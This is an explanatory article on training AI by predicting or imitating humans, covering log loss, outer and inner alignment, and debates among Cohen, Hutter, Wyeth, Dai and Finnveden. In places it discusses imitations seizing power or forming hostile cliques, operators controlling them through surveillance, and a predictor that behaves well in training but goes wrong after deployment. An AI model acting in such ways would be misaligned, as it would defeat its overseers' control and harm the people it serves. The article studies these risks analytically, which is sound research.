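# Prediction and imitation of humans as training objectives for aligned AI

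## What is being trained when a model predicts or copies people?

Prediction and imitation of humans are closely related objectives for training machine-learning systems. A system trained to predict people learns to forecast what they will write or do, while a system trained to imitate them learns to do it in their place. Both objectives matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to act on the goals people intend for them, because nobody has managed to write down human values precisely enough for a machine to maximise them. People have, however, left an enormous record of what they say and do, and a system that reproduced this record well enough might act on human values without anyone having spelled them out. Whether it would is a question first about the objective, and then about the trained models.

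### Three forms of the idea

The most common form is next-token prediction. A token is a short piece of text, a word or part of one. The model receives a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. A phone keyboard does a simpler version of this prediction when it suggests "later" after "see you". The model produced by this training, before any further tuning, is called a base model.

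Behavioural cloning trains a model on recorded pairs of a situation and what a human did in it. For a translation system, each pair holds a French sentence and a translator's English version, and the system learns to produce the English from the French. *How common is imitation?*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, points out that much of ordinary machine learning works this way, although few people describe it that way. Object-recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and transcription systems copy human transcribers.

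Conditioning uses a model that can already predict, without training it further. The user supplies some observations, usually a prompt, and samples from the model's predictions of what goes with them. For example, if the prompt is "Apple cake, serves eight" and a list of ingredients, a base model will probably continue with a method, because cookbooks put the method after the ingredients.

When a model predicts how a prompt continues, the prompt is evidence about whoever wrote it. Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* gives the example of a prompt that begins "Hi I'm Lukas and…". To continue it well, a model has to infer that the writer is named Lukas and is introducing himself, and account for whatever this implies about the rest of the world. Cloning one known translator is a narrower task, since the person stays fixed and only the sentence varies. Finnveden marks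 the difference with notation from causal inference. Cloning targets $p(Y \mid do(X=x))$, what this person would do if someone gave them $x$, while conditioning targets $p(Y \mid X=x)$, what tends to follow in a world where $x$ occurred without intervention.

Imitation and prediction are otherwise hard to tell apart because, as Finnveden notes, imitating someone means predicting what they will do and then doing it. The imitator samples an action from its own prediction and carries it out.

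### What the loss rewards

Write $p(x)$ for the probability that people produce $x$ in some situation, and $q(x)$ for the probability that the model assigns to it. When a person in fact produces $x$, the log loss is $-\log q(x)$, which is small if the model rated $x$ likely and large if it did not. To get the average over everything people do, add and subtract $\log p(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log q(x)] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log p(x)]}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

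The first term is the entropy of the human distribution, which measures how unpredictable people are. It does not contain $q$, so training cannot change it. The second is the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model, which measures how far apart the two are. It is never negative, because its negative is the sum of $p\ln(q/p)$. Since $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, that sum is at most the sum of $p(q/p-1)$, which is at most zero, and equality holds only when $q=p$ everywhere. So the loss has a single minimum, where the model matches the human distribution.

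*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) uses the same decomposition for language models. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) finds the minimum differently, by expanding the loss around $q=p$. A small change in $q$ leaves the loss unchanged to first order, but the higher-order terms raise it. The result also applies to predicting text one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. A model with the lowest possible loss on whole texts therefore also matches the human probabilities for each next token, at least after any opening that people write.

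For example, suppose someone answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time, and nothing the model can observe helps distinguish those occasions from the others. The expected loss in nats, using natural logarithms, is as follows.

| Probability the model assigns to "yes" | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
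| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The best model assigns a probability of 0.7 and still has a loss of 0.61 nats. More training will not reduce this loss, but more information might. For example, if the person's answer depends on the time of day and the model is given the time, the answer has less remaining entropy, so the minimum loss is lower.

A program that always answers "yes" will agree with this person 70% of the time. A perfect imitator, which answers "yes" with probability 0.7 independently of the person, will agree with them only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), even though it copies their habits exactly. The loss determines the probabilities, but someone still has to decide how to use them. *Misaligned by Design* (2025), which studies classifiers such as a system that diagnoses pneumonia, includes this choice in its definitions. It judges a loss function by the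 model together with the decision rule that turns the model's probabilities into a diagnosis. An imitator's decision rule is to sample from its probabilities. If it always took the most likely action instead, it would no longer be a copy of the person, even if every probability were right.

Nobody knows $p$ for real text, so nobody can compute the floor exactly. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimate the entropy of their sample of 10,000 texts at about 0.71 bits per byte. The texts average 972 bytes, so each carries roughly 690 bits of uncertainty on average. If this estimate is roughly right, even a perfect predictor of human writing would fail to predict a great deal of it.

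### Behaviour in place of a written reward

The usual alternative to copying is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. This requires someone to define the score first, and Christiano observes that outside simple and well-defined domains, it is already hard to define a reward that produces a particular behaviour.

Imagine a designer who wants a program to handle customers' phone calls and rewards it for finishing them quickly. The policy with the highest score hangs up at once. She adds a penalty for hanging up, and now the best policy is a fast wrong answer. Honesty and patience were missing from the reward because it did not occur to her that they needed stating. Recordings of good clerks already contain both. A program that copies the clerks gets the patience along with everything else, and nobody had to list it. (It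 gets the clerks' bad days too, and somebody still had to choose which clerks to record.)

The two approaches also differ as systems get stronger. A maximiser searches for $\arg\max_x R(x)$, the outcome with the highest reward, which may well be one where the designer's $R$ was mistaken. A better search finds more of these outcomes. Under log loss, a better model moves closer to $p$, and once it matches $p$, it can't improve its score by acting more strangely than people do.

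*Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* repeats Eliezer Yudkowsky's summary of why safety researchers have found this attractive. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said that trustworthy imitation of people's outward behaviour "would avert many default dooms", because those dooms consist of behaviour unlike anything humans do. This claim depends heavily on the imitation being trustworthy. The essay finds the argument only somewhat compelling, and less so than its author once did, on the ground that the line between imitation learning and reinforcement learning is blurrier than it looked.

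### Outer objective and inner alignment

The outer objective is the loss or reward that training pushes a model to optimise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of failure. Outer alignment fails when the objective doesn't match what the programmers intended, as with the reward for short phone calls. In a failure of inner alignment, the objective is fine but the trained model pursues something else.

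The paper's example of an inner failure is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, and training does not favour either goal. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. As a loose analogy, the paper notes that natural selection favoured genetic fitness but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

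*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduces the distinction to two questions. Would we like a model that really was trying to optimise the given objective? And what guarantees that the training procedure produces such a model? The 2019 paper reserves "inner alignment" for trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search among options for the ones that best serve a goal. Others use the term for any case in which a model's abilities carry over to new inputs but its objective does not. The wider use suits predictors better, since it does not require deciding first whether a language model is an optimiser.

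The training loss does not determine how a model works internally. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* illustrates this with research at Anthropic, Claude's developer. A line break is a token, so predicting where the next one falls is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude represents the quantities it uses for this prediction as helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. The formula for log loss does not specify this method, so "it only predicts the next token" describes how training selected the model but explains little of what the model does internally.

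Alex Turner, in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, objects to splitting alignment into outer and inner problems. He argues that a loss function is a tool for shaping a network and need not itself express what anybody wants. The split is still useful for studying prediction, because the optimum of the prediction loss is known exactly.

### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger also proposed a test for a loss function taken in isolation from any training method. A loss is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that scores perfectly on it is at least trying to do what we want. In symbols, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, let $L$ be a loss that gives each of them a number, and let $\ell^* = \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} L(M)$. Then $L$ is outer aligned at optimum if

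$$\text{for all } M^* \in \mathcal{M} \text{ with } L(M^*) = \ell^*, \quad M^* \text{ is trying to do what we want.}$$

"For all" makes the test strict, since a loss fails if even one model that scores perfectly on it is bad. The test is more lenient in asking only what the model is "trying" to do, because a perfect copy of a well-meaning doctor will misdiagnose patients as often as the doctor does, and Hubinger does not want to count that as misalignment. His later post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* defines "perfectly" as having optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, though critics dispute what that means for a predictor and whether any loss could pass. His own candidate was imitative amplification, which trains a model to copy a human who can consult the model. Its ideal limit, HCH, is a tree of humans consulting one another.

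Log loss on human behaviour is minimised at $q=p$, so it passes the test only if a machine that acts by sampling from $p$ is trying to do what we want.

Although no model reaches the optimum of its loss, Hubinger argues that the optimum matters because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A low loss may go with good behaviour in today's models but not in a stronger model that pushes the loss lower. Knowing that the optimum is safe reduces this risk. He argues that it almost rules out a proxy that works over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes, and also one that merely correlates with the goal, so that optimising it achieves nothing. His second reason for studying a loss by itself is that losses outlast architectures. For example, "train an image classifier" remained a workable instruction even as newer designs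 replaced the plain convolutional networks once used for it.

He concedes that problems can still arise before a model reaches the optimum. The model may learn a proxy for the objective, as the agent in the maze did, or it may do well in training for some other reason and behave differently later. This is a large concession, because no real model has reached the optimum. The definition doesn't limit how a model may behave at 0.08 nats above the minimum loss, or at any other distance from it. It gives a reason to prefer one loss to another, but no guarantee about any system that someone could build.

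### Where pure imitation stops

Only the first stage of training a frontier model in 2026 is pure imitation. Developers begin by training a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then tune it on examples of good answers. This is still behavioural cloning, but the dataset is much smaller and more carefully chosen, and the examples may come from other models as well as from people. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns which of two answers people prefer and supplies the score. In another version, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Once training uses a reward, matching the human distribution is no longer the optimum of the training objective. Results about log loss hold for the base model, but they apply to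 the finished model only to the extent that the later stages preserve the base model's behaviour.

It is hard to tell how much fine-tuning changes a model from the distance between its output distributions before and after. Kishino and colleagues compared 66 pairs of openly available models, each a base model and its fine-tuned descendant, and found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. Two training runs of one small model that differed only in their random seed ended up about 0.1 apart, so fine-tuning has a noticeable effect. But rounding a model's weights to 8 bits, a routine way to save memory, produced a divergence of 0.44. The measurements also used a fixed set of general texts, and a fine-tuned model can assign nearly the same probabilities to those texts as its base model while answering a user's question quite differently.

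## Would a perfect copy of a person's behaviour share that person's values?

If a model reached the minimum of the log loss for one particular person, and had no later stages of training, it would have copied her policy, meaning how likely she is to do each thing in any situation. If she turns down bribes, so does the copy. It is less clear whether the copy has her values, partly because having her values could mean either acting as she would or bringing about what she wants, including where she herself would fail.

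### A household at a keyboard

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), one of the plainest proposals for relying on imitation, AI safety researcher Michael Cohen asked whether systems that only imitate people could prevent anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI, for instance by policing attempts to build one. To collect training data, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, where they would respond to images, videos and other files by typing. Their keystrokes count as actions, and whatever reaches them between two actions counts as an observation. They would take turns at the computer so that everyone gets time off, and they could work together. Cohen suggests choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

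A learning program starts with a large set of candidate policies and gives each a prior probability. Cohen assumes that the set includes the household's true policy. As the typing comes in, the program raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well. Once the operators are satisfied, they stop the learning and run only the most probable candidate, which is quick because the computer no longer has to track the others. Cohen assumes unlimited computing power, so a real system would need approximations.

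In the comments, he worked out a version that goes on learning. At each step, the program estimates how much it would learn from seeing the household's next action. If the expected gain is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the people choose the action. Otherwise the program samples one from its own predictions. To see what the threshold achieves, write $w_i$ for the current probability of candidate $i$, $p_i$ for its predictions, and $q=\sum_i w_i p_i$ for the weighted mixture from which the program samples. The expected information gain is

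$$\sum_i w_i \,\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so if the total is below $\varepsilon$, the term for the true policy is too, and the KL divergence from the true policy to the mixture is less than $\varepsilon / w_{\text{true}}$. The bound is loose while $w_{\text{true}}$ is small, but it tightens as evidence accumulates. In unfamiliar situations, where the candidates disagree, the program returns control to the people.

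Cohen is confident that the result would be safe largely because he thinks humans optimise lazily and with common sense. When a commenter raised a strange possibility, such as imitations that begin to suspect they are not real, he suggested asking what the real household would do if someone summoned it at that moment.

### Takeover as bad imitation

Cohen later made a shorter argument with Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, begin with two observations about people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die would be a very poor imitation of any human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one. Since an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate well, it will probably do nothing of the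 kind. (Most of the paper answers a different worry, that some process inside the imitator could take over its behaviour.)

In the notation used earlier, if $q=p$, then $q(E)=p(E)$ for any event $E$, including a catastrophe, so a perfect copy causes a disaster exactly as often as the person would in its place. The same is not true of an agent that plans over the long term to maximise a reward, because developers train it to be as competent as possible, whether or not it resembles a human. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to restrict long-term planners without applying the same restrictions to imitation learners.

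Of the two observations, the one about control is weaker evidence than it looks. Perhaps no one has controlled humanity only because no one has been able to. Plenty of people have pursued as much power as they could get. A defender can reply that the appetite usually fades, since people with a comfortable fortune seldom gamble it on a chance to rule the world, and that people tend to gain power slowly enough for others to react. This seems true of most people in ordinary circumstances, but nobody has observed what a person does when offered total control. The observation about extinction is stronger. Wanting humanity dead means wanting one's own family and friends dead, and few people want that, so the conclusion about extinction looks sound for a perfect copy of an ordinary person.

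That conclusion is narrow, though, because it would still hold if a copy seized power, kept everyone alive and ruled them cruelly. Hubinger's definition requires a system to be trying to do what we want, and a flawless copy of a con man fails that standard without threatening human survival. Copies of decent people have faults as well. If a clerk lies to 2% of callers, a perfect imitator of the clerk will lie to about 2% of them too.

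### Values without a pointer

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) defends a more ambitious claim, that a faithful copy of someone can be aligned with that person. It imagines a machine that scans a human brain and runs the result as software. Wyeth believes that such an emulation of himself would not scheme against him, even if it ran much faster than he does. Both would still want to protect his family and friends, and both would be curious about the same mathematical problems. If so, an AI can be more capable than a person and still share his goals, though Wyeth suspects that this is essentially the only case. On this view, imitation learning is a slow substitute for the scanner. The program observes a person until its model of her is complete, and then behaves like an emulation of her.

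The argument matters for alignment because a copy of a person can skip a step that other AIs need. An AI that is not a copy must know what a person values, and something in it must also tie its decisions to that knowledge. Wyeth calls this tie a pointer. He thinks people's values are roughly as complicated as their minds, so working out what someone values comes close to running the whole mind. A pointer to a person would probably be much simpler than a model of that person, but it is very hard to construct, whereas he can see how imitation learning would construct the model. If the model itself acts, it needs no pointer, so a copy of a kind man would be kind in the way he is without having to look up his values.

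Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, but he thinks near-perfect alignment is possible only for some people. One reason is that many wishes are indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who has them. Suppose Ann wants to own a certain house by the sea. If her copy reasons and talks exactly as she does, it will also say "I want that house" and mean itself, so the two will want the same house for themselves. Wyeth notes that someone would have to re-centre such values on the original when making the copy, and that this can fail if a person's values are highly indexical. The copy of a selfish person may therefore behave exactly as she does and still compete with her.

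Wyeth expects an emulation to drift away from the person it copies over time unless it keeps studying that person. One commenter thought that a fast copy of himself would soon diverge, given how much his own values had changed in ten years. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the way their values change, and the commenter replied that this is mostly a tautology. The commenter seems right on that point, since the person endorsing the change already has the new values.

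Wyeth's argument concerns what a faithful copy would be like if someone learned to make one, not the systems that companies now train. He suspects that imitation learning with very large neural networks is unsafe by default, and he would add brain recordings to records of behaviour to make the person easier to predict.

### Telling wants from mistakes

For many purposes, people would prefer a system that pursues their aims better than they do. An obvious way to get one is to observe a person, infer what she wants and pursue it competently. The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano removes every practical obstacle to this step by assuming unlimited computing power and a lookup table that gives what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The table is, in effect, a perfect imitator. Even with it,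 he considers the problem of extracting any reasonable approximation to what that human wants wide open.

A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces her behaviour, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a system also needs a model of her mistakes, which determines what to keep from her behaviour and what to discard. More accurate prediction doesn't provide this. Existing methods mostly assume that people choose well apart from some random noise. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to maximise on their behalf. A simple model of error is close enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be for designing a city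 or running a company.

Suppose a woman buys cigarettes every morning and tells her friends that she wants to quit. She may mean it but be weak-willed, or she may be content to smoke and say otherwise to please them. Asking her would not settle which is true, because the lookup table already contains every answer she would give. An assistant would still have to decide, without knowing, whether to give her the cigarettes or hide them.

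Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a mathematical version of this difficulty. They represent what a person wants by a reward function $R$, which gives every action in every state a score between $-1$ and $1$. They represent all her rationality and biases by a planner $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. An observer who knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly must find a pair with $p(R)=\pi$. But every reward function fits, because one possible planner ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. Her behaviour on its own therefore doesn't rule out any hypothesis about what she wants. An agent acting on her behalf could serve her badly, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the worst shortfall possible.

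Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, does not work here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they construct some pairs that need only very short programs. Let $0$ be the reward function that is zero everywhere, and let $R_\pi$ give $1$ to whatever action the person takes and $0$ to every other. Let $p_\pi$ be the planner that always returns $\pi$, and let $p_g$ be a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. All the pairs below produce exactly the same behaviour. In the last row, $(\dot p,\dot R)$ is the pair that a sensible judge of the person would choose.

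| Pair | What it implies about the person | What an agent maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit | Anything at all |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | She wants to do precisely what she does | Copy her |
| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always chooses worst | Anything except what she would do |
| $(-\dot p,\,-\dot R)$ | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and plans backwards | Work against her |

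Each of the top three pairs takes only $\pi$ and a few extra lines of code to write down. No compatible pair can be much shorter than $\pi$, because applying the planner to the reward function produces $\pi$. With $K$ for program length and $c$ and $c'$ for small constants,

$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi)+c \;\le\; K(\dot p,\dot R)+c+c'.$$

So the sensible pair can be at most slightly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is more complex, roughly because it contains the behaviour plus a judgement about which parts are errors. In the last row, $(-\dot p)(-\dot R)=\dot p(\dot R)=\pi$, and adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. A preference for simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to favour a person's wants over their exact opposite.

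The result is partly informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. But anyone who designed a language to favour the sensible pair would already need to know which pair that was, so this loophole offers little help in identifying it.

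A system that copies the person needs only $\pi$, which is the same for every pair in the table, whereas a system that improves on her needs $R$, and the choice of $R$ changes what it does. A copy of the smoker buys the cigarettes and tells her friends that she wants to quit, whichever account of her is true. So the theorem rules out learning to outdo people on their own terms from observation alone, but it does not affect imitation. It also means that identical behaviour does not strictly imply identical values, although a difference in values would never show in anything the copy did in the person's place.

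Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any system which infers what people want must start from some normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they judge one another irrational and often agree about it. A perfect imitator would reproduce these judgements. If someone asked it whether a smoker really wants to quit, it would answer as the person it copies would, so its answer might be useful but would be no wiser than that person's.

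### When the person is the danger

Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, worries that even perfect copies of people could be unsafe, because people themselves may be safe only in the sort of circumstances they are used to. He calls these human safety problems, and LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page lists posts of his about them from December 2018 onwards. In the comments under *Just Imitate Humans?*, he endorsed a similar objection by a commenter called shminux. Humans are fairly benign while they have little power over others, shminux wrote, but in unusual cases they can turn against other people or even all of humanity. The commenter expected a group of powerful imitations to become a clique hostile to the real humans. More accurate imitation would not prevent this, because if power would corrupt someone, it would corrupt an exact copy of her in the same way.

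Cohen replied that he would not expect everyone to end up dead if the operators trained on well-adjusted people, however strange the imitations' situation became. He also thought the operators could stay in charge, because they choose what the imitations observe, can reward and punish them, and have complete surveillance. Keeping the imitations happy would take only a little computing time. He called this a dictator's dream and believed that real people could remain in control of even seven billion imitations. He thought this was more like the problem of maintaining power over a large population, which history suggests is solvable, than like the usual AI alignment problems.

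Dai answered that he had not seen a very robust solution to that problem either, and that running such a power structure could corrupt the values of the people at the top. Dai's argument seems the better of the two. Cohen's controls might well restrain the imitations, but they would do so by giving a few operators more power than any ruler has had, and the original worry was about people with too much power. Cohen also saw a moral difficulty in that the imitations, if they have experiences, might experience imprisonment. He hoped careful design of the training data could avoid this.

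The same disagreement recurred under *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Dai feared that people would do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies, or simply waste most of what could be achieved with them. Wyeth agreed that the terrible outcomes were frightening, but thought that good government among the emulations could prevent them. He was less troubled by waste, and said that losing 10 or 20% of the potential mattered less to him than not dying. To some extent, they are judging the plan by different standards. Wyeth offers it as a way to avoid extinction from AI, and it may be a good one. Dai is asking whether the survivors would have a future worth wanting, and knowing that a copy is faithful does little to answer that question.

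Another commenter had met a chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and some of the commenter's own distant ancestors had wanted to build communities where nobody was allowed to disagree with their religion. He thought an AI perfectly aligned with either would be as dangerous as a rogue machine. Wyeth proposed emulating more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the others could band together against the occasional sociopath, as people do now. This depends on no single emulation becoming much more powerful than the rest. It also would not protect emulations on a private server. A different commenter warned that the server's owner could do anything to them without anyone finding out.

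### Choosing whom to copy

The strength of these arguments depends on whose behaviour the system copies. Wyeth would copy particular individuals. He does not believe there is a single set of "human values" that an AI could be aligned to, only the values of individual people. If the system copies one known person, it is at least clear whose values the copy should have, and others can judge her character beforehand, but somebody has to choose her. Wyeth suggested selecting the first few groups for philosophical competence. Dai replied that such people would be unrepresentative, for example in being much more often atheists, and that the public might oppose the plan for this reason.

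Cohen's households widen the choice of people to imitate. Each observation is labelled with the number of the household receiving it, so the program can learn from all of them. An operator who wants household 2 puts a 2 in front of the next observation. If the operator doesn't specify a household, the program picks one and imitates it for a while, rather than averaging them into behaviour that resembles nobody's. Dai noticed that in an early version, the program might choose again at every step which candidate policy to treat as true. One candidate might assume good weather outside the house and another bad, so someone who asked about the weather twice could get two different answers. Cohen fixed this by sampling runs of consecutive actions together.

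The people in the households are also at work, following instructions at a keyboard that records everything they type. Someone who is honest on principle and someone who is honest for fear of losing the job may leave identical records for as long as the job lasts. Their full policies differ, and so would perfect copies of them, but the recordings might not include any situations where the two act differently.

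Base models copy neither a chosen person nor a hired group. They learn from the text of an enormous number of writers, so the distribution they match is a mixture,

$$p(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x),$$

where $p_i$ describes what writer $i$ produces and $w_i$ is that writer's share of the training text. People who write a great deal count for more than people who write little, whatever their character. After a prompt $c$, the weight of each writer becomes proportional to $w_i\,p_i(c)$, so the prompt does roughly the job of Cohen's household number, though it may leave many candidates in play. The mixture as a whole need not have any person's values. It contains generous writers and spiteful ones in proportion to their output, and a perfect model would reproduce both.

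This weakens the reassurance in Cohen and Hutter's phrase "very few humans". Suppose that one in a thousand conversations in the training text involves a malicious writer, and that nothing in the prompt reveals the malice. A perfect model will then continue as a malicious writer in about one in a thousand conversations, or about a thousand times a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Most of this malice would be petty. But copying everyone includes the malicious few, whereas somebody who copies one well-chosen person can hope that she is not among them.

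What people write also differs from what they do. A crime novelist may describe a dozen poisonings and never harm anyone, and a model that imitates her writing perfectly will describe them too. The model is as harmless as she is while its output is only a story. But if an operator connects it to software that carries out what it writes, it can do things that she never would.

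## What counts as a perfect prediction outside the training data?

A perfect copy is easy to define when the human distribution $p$ is given. For a base model, $p$ often isn't given, because users type prompts that appear nowhere in the training text. For example, someone might paste in an email that arrived this morning and let the model continue with a reply. If nobody has answered the email yet, there is no human reply to score the model against.

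Write $\mu(x)$ for how often the prompt $x$ comes up in the text that developers use to judge the model. The model's loss above the minimum is then

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

A prompt with $\mu(x)=0$ adds nothing to this sum, whatever the model does with it. Two models can therefore score perfectly on the training text and disagree completely about an email written after that text was collected. Giving every possible prompt some weight would prevent this, but then someone would have to specify $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for prompts that no human has ever continued. "The optimal predictor" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses both the prompts and the correct $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for each.

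In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger judges a model on every input it is ever given, both in training and in use. Commenters objected that this set is finite, so a table of memorised answers would score perfectly, though it hardly seems to be trying to do what anyone wants. Hubinger did not want to require good answers on every input the model *could* meet, because that relies on a counterfactual and is harder to define. The objection is fair, but nobody could build the table, because it would need answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. A more practical problem is that nobody can confirm that a model meets this standard until it is no longer in use.

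### No room to work against us

Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* uses the same choice of inputs to dispute another of Hubinger's claims. Hubinger argued that "microscope AI", a proposal to train a predictor and then study its internals for knowledge, is probably not outer aligned. He reasoned that perfect prediction might amount to ideal inference from a universal prior, which gives a starting probability to every program that could have generated the data, and that this prior may favour programs with hostile goals.

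Finnveden replies that imitation is also prediction, so the same objection would apply to imitative amplification, Hubinger's own candidate. He also thinks the objection misdescribes the optimum. There are many universal priors, and they make different predictions, so most of them are not optimal. The one that predicts best on every input it receives can't sacrifice accuracy to pursue other goals. For example, a model that answers every science question correctly can't give a misleading answer to one, because that answer would be wrong.

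A hostile predictor could still answer correctly throughout training and testing and go wrong only after deployment, and its developers might have no way to tell. Finnveden argues that such a model was never optimal, and that malign priors are therefore a problem of inner alignment. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed in the comments and added that with infinite data the problem disappears for any universal prior.

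The argument works, but it is close to true by definition, since a model that is right about every input it receives is also right whenever a wrong answer would hurt us. Correct answers can also do harm. For example, a correct reply to someone who wants to make nerve gas helps them make it, even though a correct reply can't be deceptive.

### Filling in the missing answers

For some tasks, the right answer is easy to define. A program can check whether a chess model won its game, and a prediction of what a camera will record can be checked against the recording. If developers pay people to label pictures, a perfect model gives the label those people would have given. Nobody asks them once training is over, but it still makes sense to ask how they would have labelled a new picture. Internet text has no such labeller, so Finnveden looks for a hypothetical process that would produce much more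 text of the same kind. He uses GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as his example and considers three options.

One option is to define a perfect prediction as whatever a universal prior predicts after being updated on the training text. Finnveden rejects this because that standard would probably be malign, and almost nothing would count as outer aligned. This definition would also make the right answer depend on the programming language used to define the prior.

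Another option is to generalise as humans would if they became very good at predicting the training text. This is closer to what people want, but it is least clear for models far more capable than any human, where it matters most. Finnveden mentions a proposal by Christiano for extending human judgement that far, and says that becoming confident in it would require solving many alignment problems.

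His third option starts from a moment in the past, such as the creation of the internet, and considers every future that could have followed, with quantum fluctuations as the only source of chance. Quantum mechanics gives each future a weight. He keeps only the futures in which researchers in 2020 trained a model with GPT-3's design on exactly GPT-3's data. Most of these futures also contain text that the researchers held back, and the weighted collection of all that text is the distribution to predict. Because GPT-3's data contains so many details about our world, the remaining futures would closely resemble it.

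Finnveden calls this mostly well defined but worries that it is contrived. It may also break down on unusual prompts. For example, nobody in 2020 knew the prime factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number. A prompt containing the correct factors would be so unlikely in text from that year that the few possible worlds containing it might be very strange. A perfect predictor would have to continue the prompt as if it came from one of those worlds.

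The physical measure probably comes closest to what people mean by "the right continuation", but nobody can calculate it. In practice, developers test the model on text they held back from training. This measures how well the model predicts similar text, but it doesn't settle what counts as a perfect prediction for new kinds of prompts.

### Reading a prompt and being handed one

Even once the distribution is settled, the correct continuation depends on whether someone wrote the prompt unasked, $p(Y\mid X=x)$, or was given it, $p(Y\mid do(X=x))$, a distinction Finnveden makes.

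Suppose that one writer in a hundred is a doctor and that everyone writes the same amount. Doctors begin one text in a hundred with "The X-ray shows", and other people begin one in ten thousand that way. The next sentence is medically sound 90% of the time if a doctor writes it and 10% of the time otherwise. Among texts that really begin this way, about half are by doctors, since $0.01\times 0.01$ nearly equals $0.99\times 0.0001$. The next sentence is therefore sound about 50% of the time.

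If someone instead picks a writer at random, types "The X-ray shows" on her screen and asks her to continue, the words are no longer evidence about her, because she didn't choose them. The probability that she is a doctor is still one in a hundred, so her next sentence is sound only about 11% of the time.

Training on a large collection of text aims at the 50%. Users usually want this, because it leads the model to continue a medical opening with medical text. But the user is intervening. A programmer who types "The X-ray shows" has no X-ray, and a perfect predictor will continue the text as though there were a fair chance that a doctor had one. A prompt could just as well suggest an author whom nobody wants the model to imitate, such as an AI with bad intentions.

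### Can a predictor be aligned at all?

Shah accepted Finnveden's point about priors but doubted that "aligned" means much for a system like this. He asked Finnveden to consider an image classifier that counts as outer aligned at optimum, and whether its loss would still be aligned if it swapped the labels for cats and dogs, or labelled humans as gorillas. If the loss would still be aligned in both cases, Shah argued, the word tells us very little. If it would be aligned in neither, the original loss should fail too, because someone could surely improve its categories as well. Shah would keep "aligned" for a system that could do harm but doesn't, and call a system with no harmful action available "safe". Finnveden answered that the mislabelling classifier is aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the view that the question makes no sense.

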